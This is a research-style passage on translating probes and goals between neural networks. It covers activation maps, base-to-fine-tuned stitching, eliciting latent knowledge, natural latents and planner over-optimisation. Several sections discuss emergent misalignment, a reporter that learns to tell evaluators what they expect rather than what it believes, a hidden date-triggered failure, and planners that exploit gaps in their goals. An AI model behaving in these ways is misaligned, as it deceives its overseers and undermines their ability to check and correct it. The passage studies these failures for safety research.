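Sudakov and colleagues trained maps for all 42 ordered pairs of seven chat models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They used about 1,000 conversations to train and validate the maps and 300 prompts to test them. Limiting each receiver layer to a single sender layer made the maps worse.

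They then transferred a probe that predicts whether a model will answer a trivia question wrongly, a task they call hallucination detection. For pairs in which the receiver has more layers than the sender, the table compares how often the mapped activation's nearest neighbour was the receiver's true activation for that prompt with how well the transferred probe worked. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

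| Map | Correct nearest neighbour | Hallucination probe, AUC |
|---|---|---|
| MATCHA | 81% | 0.693 |
| One layer, matched by relative depth | 69% | 0.664 |
| Linear regression for each layer (Command-V) | 63% | 0.601 |
| Layers weighted by CKA | 57% | 0.597 |
| Optimal transport | 4% | 0.652 |

MATCHA was best on both measures. The optimal-transport map hardly ever retrieved the right activation, but its probe beat those of two maps that retrieved it more than half the time. Retrieval and the usefulness of one probe are therefore different properties, even when both are averaged over many model pairs.

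The AUCs alone do not show how much the maps lost, because a probe trained directly on the sender would also make mistakes. Another problem is that the map is trained to reproduce what the receiver would compute on the same question. With a perfect map, the receiver's probe would predict whether the receiver was about to be wrong, but the user wants to know about the sender. If each model gets half the questions wrong, and both are right or both are wrong on 80 per cent of them, a perfect map and a perfect probe would give an AUC of only 0.8 for the sender's errors.

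The same difficulty arises for any concept about the network itself, such as whether it is uncertain or about to break a rule. The concept "a person is in the aisle" is easier to transfer because it refers to the same fact for both networks.

### Do safety-relevant concepts transfer less well?

The evidence does not show that safety-relevant concepts as a group transfer worse than others. The hallucination probe was only moderately accurate, but Sudakov and colleagues did not transfer an ordinary concept through the same maps for comparison. In a small test on refusal, Bello and colleagues found that vectors transferred between the two Gemma models worked about as well as the models' own. Sudakov and colleagues also transferred refusal-related steering, and MATCHA gave better results than the other maps. Grant's toxicity comparison did not isolate a concept.

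Frequency in the fitting data and the type of text are better-supported predictors of failure. A map fitted on general web text may do badly on safety-relevant cases for both reasons, since they are often rare in that text and many occur in chats, which use special tokens that the text lacks. To test whether anything else makes these cases harder to transfer, researchers would need to compare, for example, harmfulness with an ordinary concept that is equally common in the fitting data and equally easy to probe in each model.

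### Joining a base model to its fine-tuned version

A base model and a fine-tuned version of it share coordinates, so researchers can join them without a learned map, which could itself introduce errors. Sharma and Trivedi (2026) do this in *Representational Inertia* by replacing a fine-tuned model's activations at one layer with the base model's, both for the prompt and for each generated token. The later fine-tuned layers then run as usual.

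When the join was deep enough, the combined model usually remained fluent but reverted towards the base model's behaviour. This held for several trained behaviours, including refusal. The later layers, which training had changed, could still process the base model's activations but did not restore what training had added.

One experiment used Qwen2.5 models fine-tuned on bad medical advice. Such training can cause "emergent misalignment", in which a model also gives harmful answers on unrelated subjects. In the 14-billion-parameter model, stitching in the original model's activations reduced misaligned answers from 35.6 per cent to 13.5 per cent at layer 19 and 5.0 per cent at layer 20. Medical advice was still poor, scoring 46.5 and 58.3 out of 100 respectively, compared with 81.9 for the original model. Testing only unrelated subjects would have made the repair at layer 20 look nearly complete.

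Sharma and Trivedi also measured how far the hybrid's next-word predictions diverged from those of each parent. In the 7-billion-parameter model, a join at layer 8 gave a misaligned rate of 6 per cent. (Another test in the paper gave 19 per cent at that layer, against 35 per cent without the join.) The hybrid's predictions diverged by 0.06 from the fine-tuned model's and by 1.13 from the original model's. They stayed close to the fine-tuned model's even though the misaligned rate had moved most of the way to the original model's.

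The mismatch can also go the other way. On harmful requests, deep joins brought the refusal rates of two other models close to those of the base models. The hybrids' next-word predictions diverged from the base models' by only 0.04 per token, yet a judging model, which could also answer "neither", rated only 40 to 50 per cent of the responses as closer to the base model's in content, style or stance. Such small differences can still produce different texts because a divergence of 0.04 per token adds up to 4 over 100 tokens, and one changed word can alter everything after it. Similar behaviour rates therefore do not show whether two systems respond alike to any particular input.

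### Similar representations, different answers

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, studied six base models and their post-trained versions, which were trained further to act as assistants. The study used linear probes to classify German texts as written by a person or an AI, and asked the models to classify them too. The typical probe's score, converted to AUROC, was 0.83 on short chat messages and 0.97 on newspaper segments.

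The models' answers were much worse. A post-trained Qwen3 model scored about 0.24 on the newspaper segments, so it tended to rate human texts as more likely to be AI-written than AI texts. Post-training lowered the answers' sensitivity on average in all six model families, though only slightly in two. The probes' success does not show that the models had a special concept of authorship, because a classifier based on word frequencies did at least as well.

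To locate the change, Laubrock exchanged activations between checkpoints of two models. From the middle layers onwards, exchanging activations at the question and answer positions transferred the change in the answers, while exchanging those at the text positions did not. In earlier layers, the text positions contributed in one of the models. Post-training therefore mainly changed how the models used information about the text, although in several cases it also changed the representation.

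For true and false statements containing "not", post-training had the opposite effect. Probes could identify the true statements almost perfectly in every model, but several base models did not use this information in their answers, which post-training corrected.

A goal specification that uses the output of a stable probe could therefore remain valid after training that changes a model's answers. Those answers are a poor check on the probe, since they can differ from its output when the probe is right.

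A probe can fail on new data even in the model it was trained on. Laubrock's probes, trained on newspaper segments, ranked chat messages in the wrong order in the Gemma 3 and Qwen3 models, with an AUROC of about 0.37 for Gemma. A perfect map between models would preserve this error. If the warehouse company fitted its "person in the aisle" probe on daytime recordings, it would have to test the probe at night on both the old and new networks.

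## Validating a goal where people cannot label the cases

The tests described so far need someone who knows the right answer, such as the worker who walked into the aisle or the programmer of the simulator. But a goal may also have to score situations that nobody can check. A map could pass every available test and still be wrong in those situations, so it matters whether any finite set of tests could be enough.

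### The vault and its two translators

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imaginary vault that uses many sensors and moving parts to protect a diamond. A predictor network receives the start of a camera recording and a plan for operating the vault, and predicts the rest of the recording. A planner tests many plans with the predictor and carries out the one whose predicted recording looks best to people.

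Some plans keep the diamond safe, while others let a thief take it and leave a picture of it in front of the camera. The predictor must represent this tampering somewhere in its activations to predict correctly that the camera will show the picture, even though the predicted recording does not reveal the tampering. Christiano and colleagues call such information latent knowledge. They want to train a "reporter", an extra output attached to the predictor's activations, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?"

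Training could produce either of two reporters. The direct translator converts the predictor's variables into human terms, much as de Blanc's map converts a new model's states into an old one's. If the predictor has a variable for what occupies each point in space, the direct translator checks whether any point inside the vault contains the diamond. The human simulator uses only the plan and the predicted recording, and works out what a person who saw them would conclude. Their answers to the question about the diamond would be:

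| Situation | Camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet night | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| Theft in full view | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| Theft behind a picture that later rips | Ripped picture | No | No |
| Theft behind a flawless picture | Diamond | No | Yes |

People can label the first three rows correctly, and both reporters answer them correctly, so adding a million more cases like these would not distinguish the reporters. If the labellers sometimes make mistakes, the human simulator has the lower training loss because it reproduces those mistakes.

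A map between two networks has the same ambiguity, with the old network in place of the human. Suppose the warehouse's new cameras can capture people in the dark and the old ones could not. One map could convert the new network's information about people into the old network's representation. Another could predict what the old network would have computed from the old cameras. The two maps agree on well-lit recordings, but on dark ones direct matching favours the second, which reproduces the old network's mistakes.

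### Better labels

Christiano and colleagues considered three ways to label harder cases. In one, a person could operate the vault, try to fool the other observers, and then label what really happened. But a reporter that simulates a person checking every trick a human could think of would also get these cases right, and it would still miss an attack that relies on physics no human understands.

AI assistants could extend what people understand, but training them to explain everything the predictor has learned might take far more resources than training the predictor. People could also adopt whatever model of the world predicts best, but that model may have no variable for "diamond", in which case they could use it to label only the raw observations.

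Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turn the argument into theorems. In their model, an evaluator rewards an answer if it matches the evaluator's own best guess. An agent is "robustly capable" if it behaves optimally under every change of distribution being considered. They prove two results:

- If the evaluator makes mistakes during training and the agent can learn how they arise, every robustly capable agent gives the evaluator's answers instead of reporting its own beliefs.
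- If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that is indifferent between robustly capable agents may still produce the agent that copies the evaluator.

One example is an engineer who labels computer code as correct or faulty. Even if every label is right, an agent could learn to predict either whether the code is correct or whether the engineer would call it correct. The two predictions differ only on code whose faults are too subtle for the engineer to find.

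The result for a perfect evaluator shows that good behaviour in training cannot guarantee honest answers elsewhere, but it does not establish how likely the bad outcome is. It also depends heavily on the indifference condition, which real training does not meet, because gradient descent finds some solutions more easily than others and developers can add preferences of their own. A method that considers a network's internal structure as well as its behaviour might still succeed. Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent and its developers describe the world with the same variables, so the difficulty exists even when no one has to translate between different concepts.

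### Penalising the human simulator

If labelled cases cannot separate the reporters, a penalty on how they compute their answers might. Training would then minimise

$$L(r) + \lambda\, C(r),$$

where $L(r)$ is the reporter's loss on labelled questions, $C(r)$ is some cost, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The direct translator and the human simulator have the same $L$, so training should prefer whichever has the lower $C$. Christiano and colleagues tried several costs and found a counterexample to each.

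A direct translator can be simpler than a human simulator, because it needs only the definitions of the concepts in the questions, while the simulator needs a whole model of how people reason about the world. But the translator may grow as the predictor becomes less like a human model, and the simulator's size does not depend on the predictor. If the predictor works with atoms or quantum fields, the definition of "diamond" in its terms may be very long. At some point the simulator becomes the simpler model.

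**Speed.** The simulator has to reason through the whole recording to answer a single question, whereas the translator can reuse what the predictor has already computed. But with $10^{13}$ variables to search, even the translator may be slow, and the human reasoning needed for the training cases may be easy. Christiano and colleagues consider this counterexample less decisive than the others, and they leave open the possibility that a training set with sufficiently hard reasoning problems could give the translator a lasting advantage.

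A related penalty discourages the reporter from reading variables that the predictor computes late. The predictor can compute that the diamond is gone before it computes what the camera will show, so the translator should be able to rely on earlier variables. But the thief could put up a flawless picture first and decide later whether to steal the diamond. People are then certain to believe that the diamond is safe before its fate is decided, and a reporter could reduce its penalty by answering "yes" as soon as the picture is up.

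Consistency checks might expose a human simulator. If two thefts were almost identical except that the picture rips in one of them, the simulator would report only that theft, and someone who compared the two answers would become suspicious. But a bad reporter could learn to pass every consistency check people can apply. If those checks are simple compared with the predictor, this might take less computation than translating honestly. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that this argument is far from conclusive.

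### What has been answered since

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, which had published the vault report, offered prizes for new proposals. According to the center's *ELK prize results*, 32 of the 197 entries won a prize, generally because they overcame every counterexample listed so far. The center then described a new counterexample to each of the main prizewinning approaches.

One winning idea was to penalise abrupt changes in a reporter's answers. Suppose a thief raises a screen in front of the camera in 1 second, then in 0.5, then in 0.25, until the tenth attempt is too fast for the camera to catch. The real situation barely changes between the ninth and tenth attempts, but the human simulator's answer flips. However, the predictor's activations may not change smoothly with the world. If it stores facts as something like sentences, inserting the equivalent of "not" barely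 changes the activations but greatly changes what they represent, so the penalty would also apply to an honest translator.

Another idea was to train a series of gradually more complex predictors and update the reporter in small steps. A company that often replaces its networks might try to preserve its goal this way. This may fail because a predictor can acquire an entirely new way of predicting that at first has very little influence on its output. The honest translator then needs a complete new part all at once, and adding a human simulator for that part may be simpler.

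The center rejects a method if it can describe any plausible network on which the method fails. Its counterexamples therefore show a company what could go wrong, but not how often trained networks fail in these ways.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a way to train a model without labels. On a task where human labels were 60 per cent accurate, the method reached 80 per cent accuracy, the same as training on correct labels. It failed when the desired concept was a preference for poems that mention the sun, because the preference was arbitrary and the model had no way to infer it.

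*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested label-free methods, and methods trained on easier, labelled questions, under harder conditions. In one test, a model had to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to a maths problem, and the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of them, chosen at random. In another, it had to judge whether political statements were factually correct, but most methods picked up the statements' political leaning instead. A third test used training sets in which 99 or 100 per cent of the computer commands were safe. No method did well reliably on any of the challenges, and combining methods helped only partly.

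Both studies used questions with known answers and kept those answers for the final check. The warehouse company could do the same by carrying over the concept "a person is in the aisle" without labels, then checking the result against labelled frames. Success would support the method for similar concepts, but it would be weaker evidence about concepts that people cannot label, because these may also be harder to carry over.

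The Alignment Research Center itself has moved towards explaining how networks compute their outputs. Its *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposed checking whether the diamond appears on camera for the normal reason, which is that the camera picks up light from a stable object. When a flawless picture hides a theft, the image stays the same for a different reason, and a method that could detect this would not need anyone to label the theft. By June 2026, however, the center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* described this work as mostly set aside for now, and acknowledged that nobody had yet turned the idea into a precise mathematical conjecture.

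The center now focuses on estimating the rate of rare failures from a network's weights instead of from sampled inputs. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a network that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Random tests before then would probably never trigger the failure. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano estimates that the center has about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time.

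### When translation is guaranteed

Wentworth and Lorell give a more hopeful result, because under certain conditions a concept in one model must be a function of the variables in another. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be two parts of the world that both models predict, such as the views from cameras at opposite ends of an aisle. Let $C$ be a concept in the old model and $\Lambda$ the new model's internal variables. There are three conditions:

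- **Agreement:** both models assign the same probabilities to all combinations of $X_1$ and $X_2$.
- **Mediation:** once $\Lambda$ is known, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent, so $\Lambda$ accounts for everything that links the two views.
- **Redundancy:** either view alone is enough to determine the concept, so $C = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$.

Given $\Lambda$, $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ are independent, but they are also always equal. A quantity independent of itself cannot vary, so $\Lambda$ determines $C$.

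A "natural latent" satisfies both mediation and redundancy. For example, in a gas at equilibrium, any reasonably large region reveals the temperature, and given the temperature, the details of distant regions are roughly independent.

Wentworth and Lorell also prove a converse for concepts that satisfy mediation. If the first view does not determine $C$, another model could use that view as its internal variable, which would trivially satisfy mediation but would not determine $C$. Therefore, only natural latents are guaranteed to translate into every model that meets the conditions, although other concepts may translate into a particular model.

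The theorem also covers approximate cases. Let $\varepsilon_{\text{med}}$ be the error in mediation, measured as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, and let $\varepsilon_{\text{red}}$ be the most uncertainty about $C$ that remains after seeing either view. Then

$$H(C \mid \Lambda) \le \varepsilon_{\text{med}} + 2\,\varepsilon_{\text{red}},$$

where $H(C \mid \Lambda)$ is the average uncertainty about the concept once the new model's variables are known.

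Wentworth and Lorell illustrate this with a coin of unknown bias, flipped in two batches of 1,000. Let $C$ be the more common side in the first batch. $C$ can nearly always be inferred from the second batch, with 0.058 bits of uncertainty remaining on average. The flips are independent given the bias, so the mediation error is zero. The theorem therefore guarantees that the bias determines $C$ to within about 0.12 bits.

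This bound is an average, so it has the same weakness with rare events as the stitching loss. If a person appears in one frame in 10,000, the uncertainty about whether someone is there is only about 0.0015 bits. A bound of 0.12 bits is about 80 times larger, so the new model's variables could contain no information about people and still satisfy it. The company could apply the theorem to a set of situations in which half the aisles are occupied, which raises the uncertainty to 1 bit, but it would then have to check that both models make the same predictions on that set.

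The conditions are also hard to meet. Training a network only to drive does little to make it account for everything that links two camera views, although training it to predict future images might come closer. Redundancy fails if only one camera can see a person crouching behind a bin. It also fails in the vault if the observations are camera recordings, since a flawless picture leaves no trace of the theft in them. A guarantee based on such recordings therefore does not cover the case that people cannot label.

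Wentworth and Lorell note that natural latents do not always exist. When the conditions hold, their theorem guarantees that a translation exists but does not provide it, and they leave open how to work out which words refer to which latents. Even with the guarantee, the company would have to find the right function and test it.

### Networks without discrete concepts

De Blanc's construction, the vault example and natural latents all assume that a model contains variables that stand for things in the world, but a trained network may have no such variables. A layered network $f$ can be split after any layer into an earlier part $O$ and a later part $R$, so that $f = R \circ O$. Because the equation holds for every split, it does not identify one where $O$ turns inputs into concepts and $R$ reasons with them. Each layer may also form new features, all the way to the output, in which case no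 such split exists.

Christiano and colleagues worry most about "messy" mismatches, in which parts of a network's computation have no short description in human terms. They still use a tidy predictor in their examples, because they expect a method that fails on a tidy predictor to do no better on a messy one. This is a reasonable defence of their counterexamples, but it does not support a positive result such as Wentworth and Lorell's, which needs the variables to exist. Friedl and colleagues ask what an honest answer would mean if the question concerned something absent from the agent's model of the world.

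The warehouse company needs only one function of the new network's activations that gives the right "person" reading wherever the robot will work, not a division of the whole network into concepts. Such a function may exist even if the information is spread over many layers. But, as with unrestricted alignment maps, a flexible function can fit the recorded frames by doing much of the recognition itself, and it has to if the new network has no compact representation of a person.

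Some cases may have no right answer. If a worker in the next aisle reaches into this one, the old probe will produce a reading, but the company may never have decided whether an arm counts as a person in the aisle. Christiano and colleagues set such borderline cases aside and consider only answers that are clearly wrong. But if the company's robot will encounter these cases, the company has to decide how the goal applies to them.

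### Choosing the best of many plans

An error rate measured on ordinary situations can be very misleading once a planner uses the translated goal to choose actions. Suppose the true values of the robot's ordinary plans are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the translated goal scores these plans correctly. One plan in 10,000 sends the robot through an occupied aisle that the translated goal misclassifies as empty. That plan's true value is −1,000, but its score is 2 because the shortcut saves time and the penalty for endangering a person is missing.

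If the planner draws plans at random and carries out the one with the highest score, the results are:

| Plans compared | Chance of choosing a misread plan | Average score of chosen plan | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.91 | −0.09 |
| 100 | 1.0% | 1.00 | −8.97 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 1.09 | −94.3 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1.63 | −632 |

A planner that compares $N$ plans has a $1 - (1 - 0.0001)^N$ chance of choosing a misread one, because a single misread plan outscores all the ordinary ones. As the planner compares more plans, the scores improve but the true outcomes get much worse. Anyone who monitored only the scores would think the extra search was helping.

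The result depends on misread plans having unusually high scores. If their scores were spread like those of ordinary plans, the planner would choose one only 0.01 per cent of the time, however many plans it compared. But a goal that misses a danger also leaves out the penalty for it, so plans that exploit the error will often score higher than safe ones. In the vault, a human simulator would give a perfect deception as good a score as real protection, and the planner would choose the deception whenever it was easier to achieve. A planner that improves its plans step by step can also find such errors much faster than random sampling, as an adversarial search does.

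Testing has to be far stricter when the company is choosing among many plans. To keep the chance of choosing a misread plan below 1 per cent when comparing 10,000 plans, it needs an error rate of about one in a million. Showing this with 95 per cent confidence would take about three million independent test plans without an error, and someone would have to label them all correctly.

Searching less hard reduces the danger. If the planner picked at random from the 100 highest-scoring plans out of 10,000, the chance of choosing a misread plan would fall from 63 per cent to about 1 per cent. That is still 100 times the error rate on ordinary plans, and with a penalty of 1,000 per collision, the average true value of the chosen plan would be about −9.
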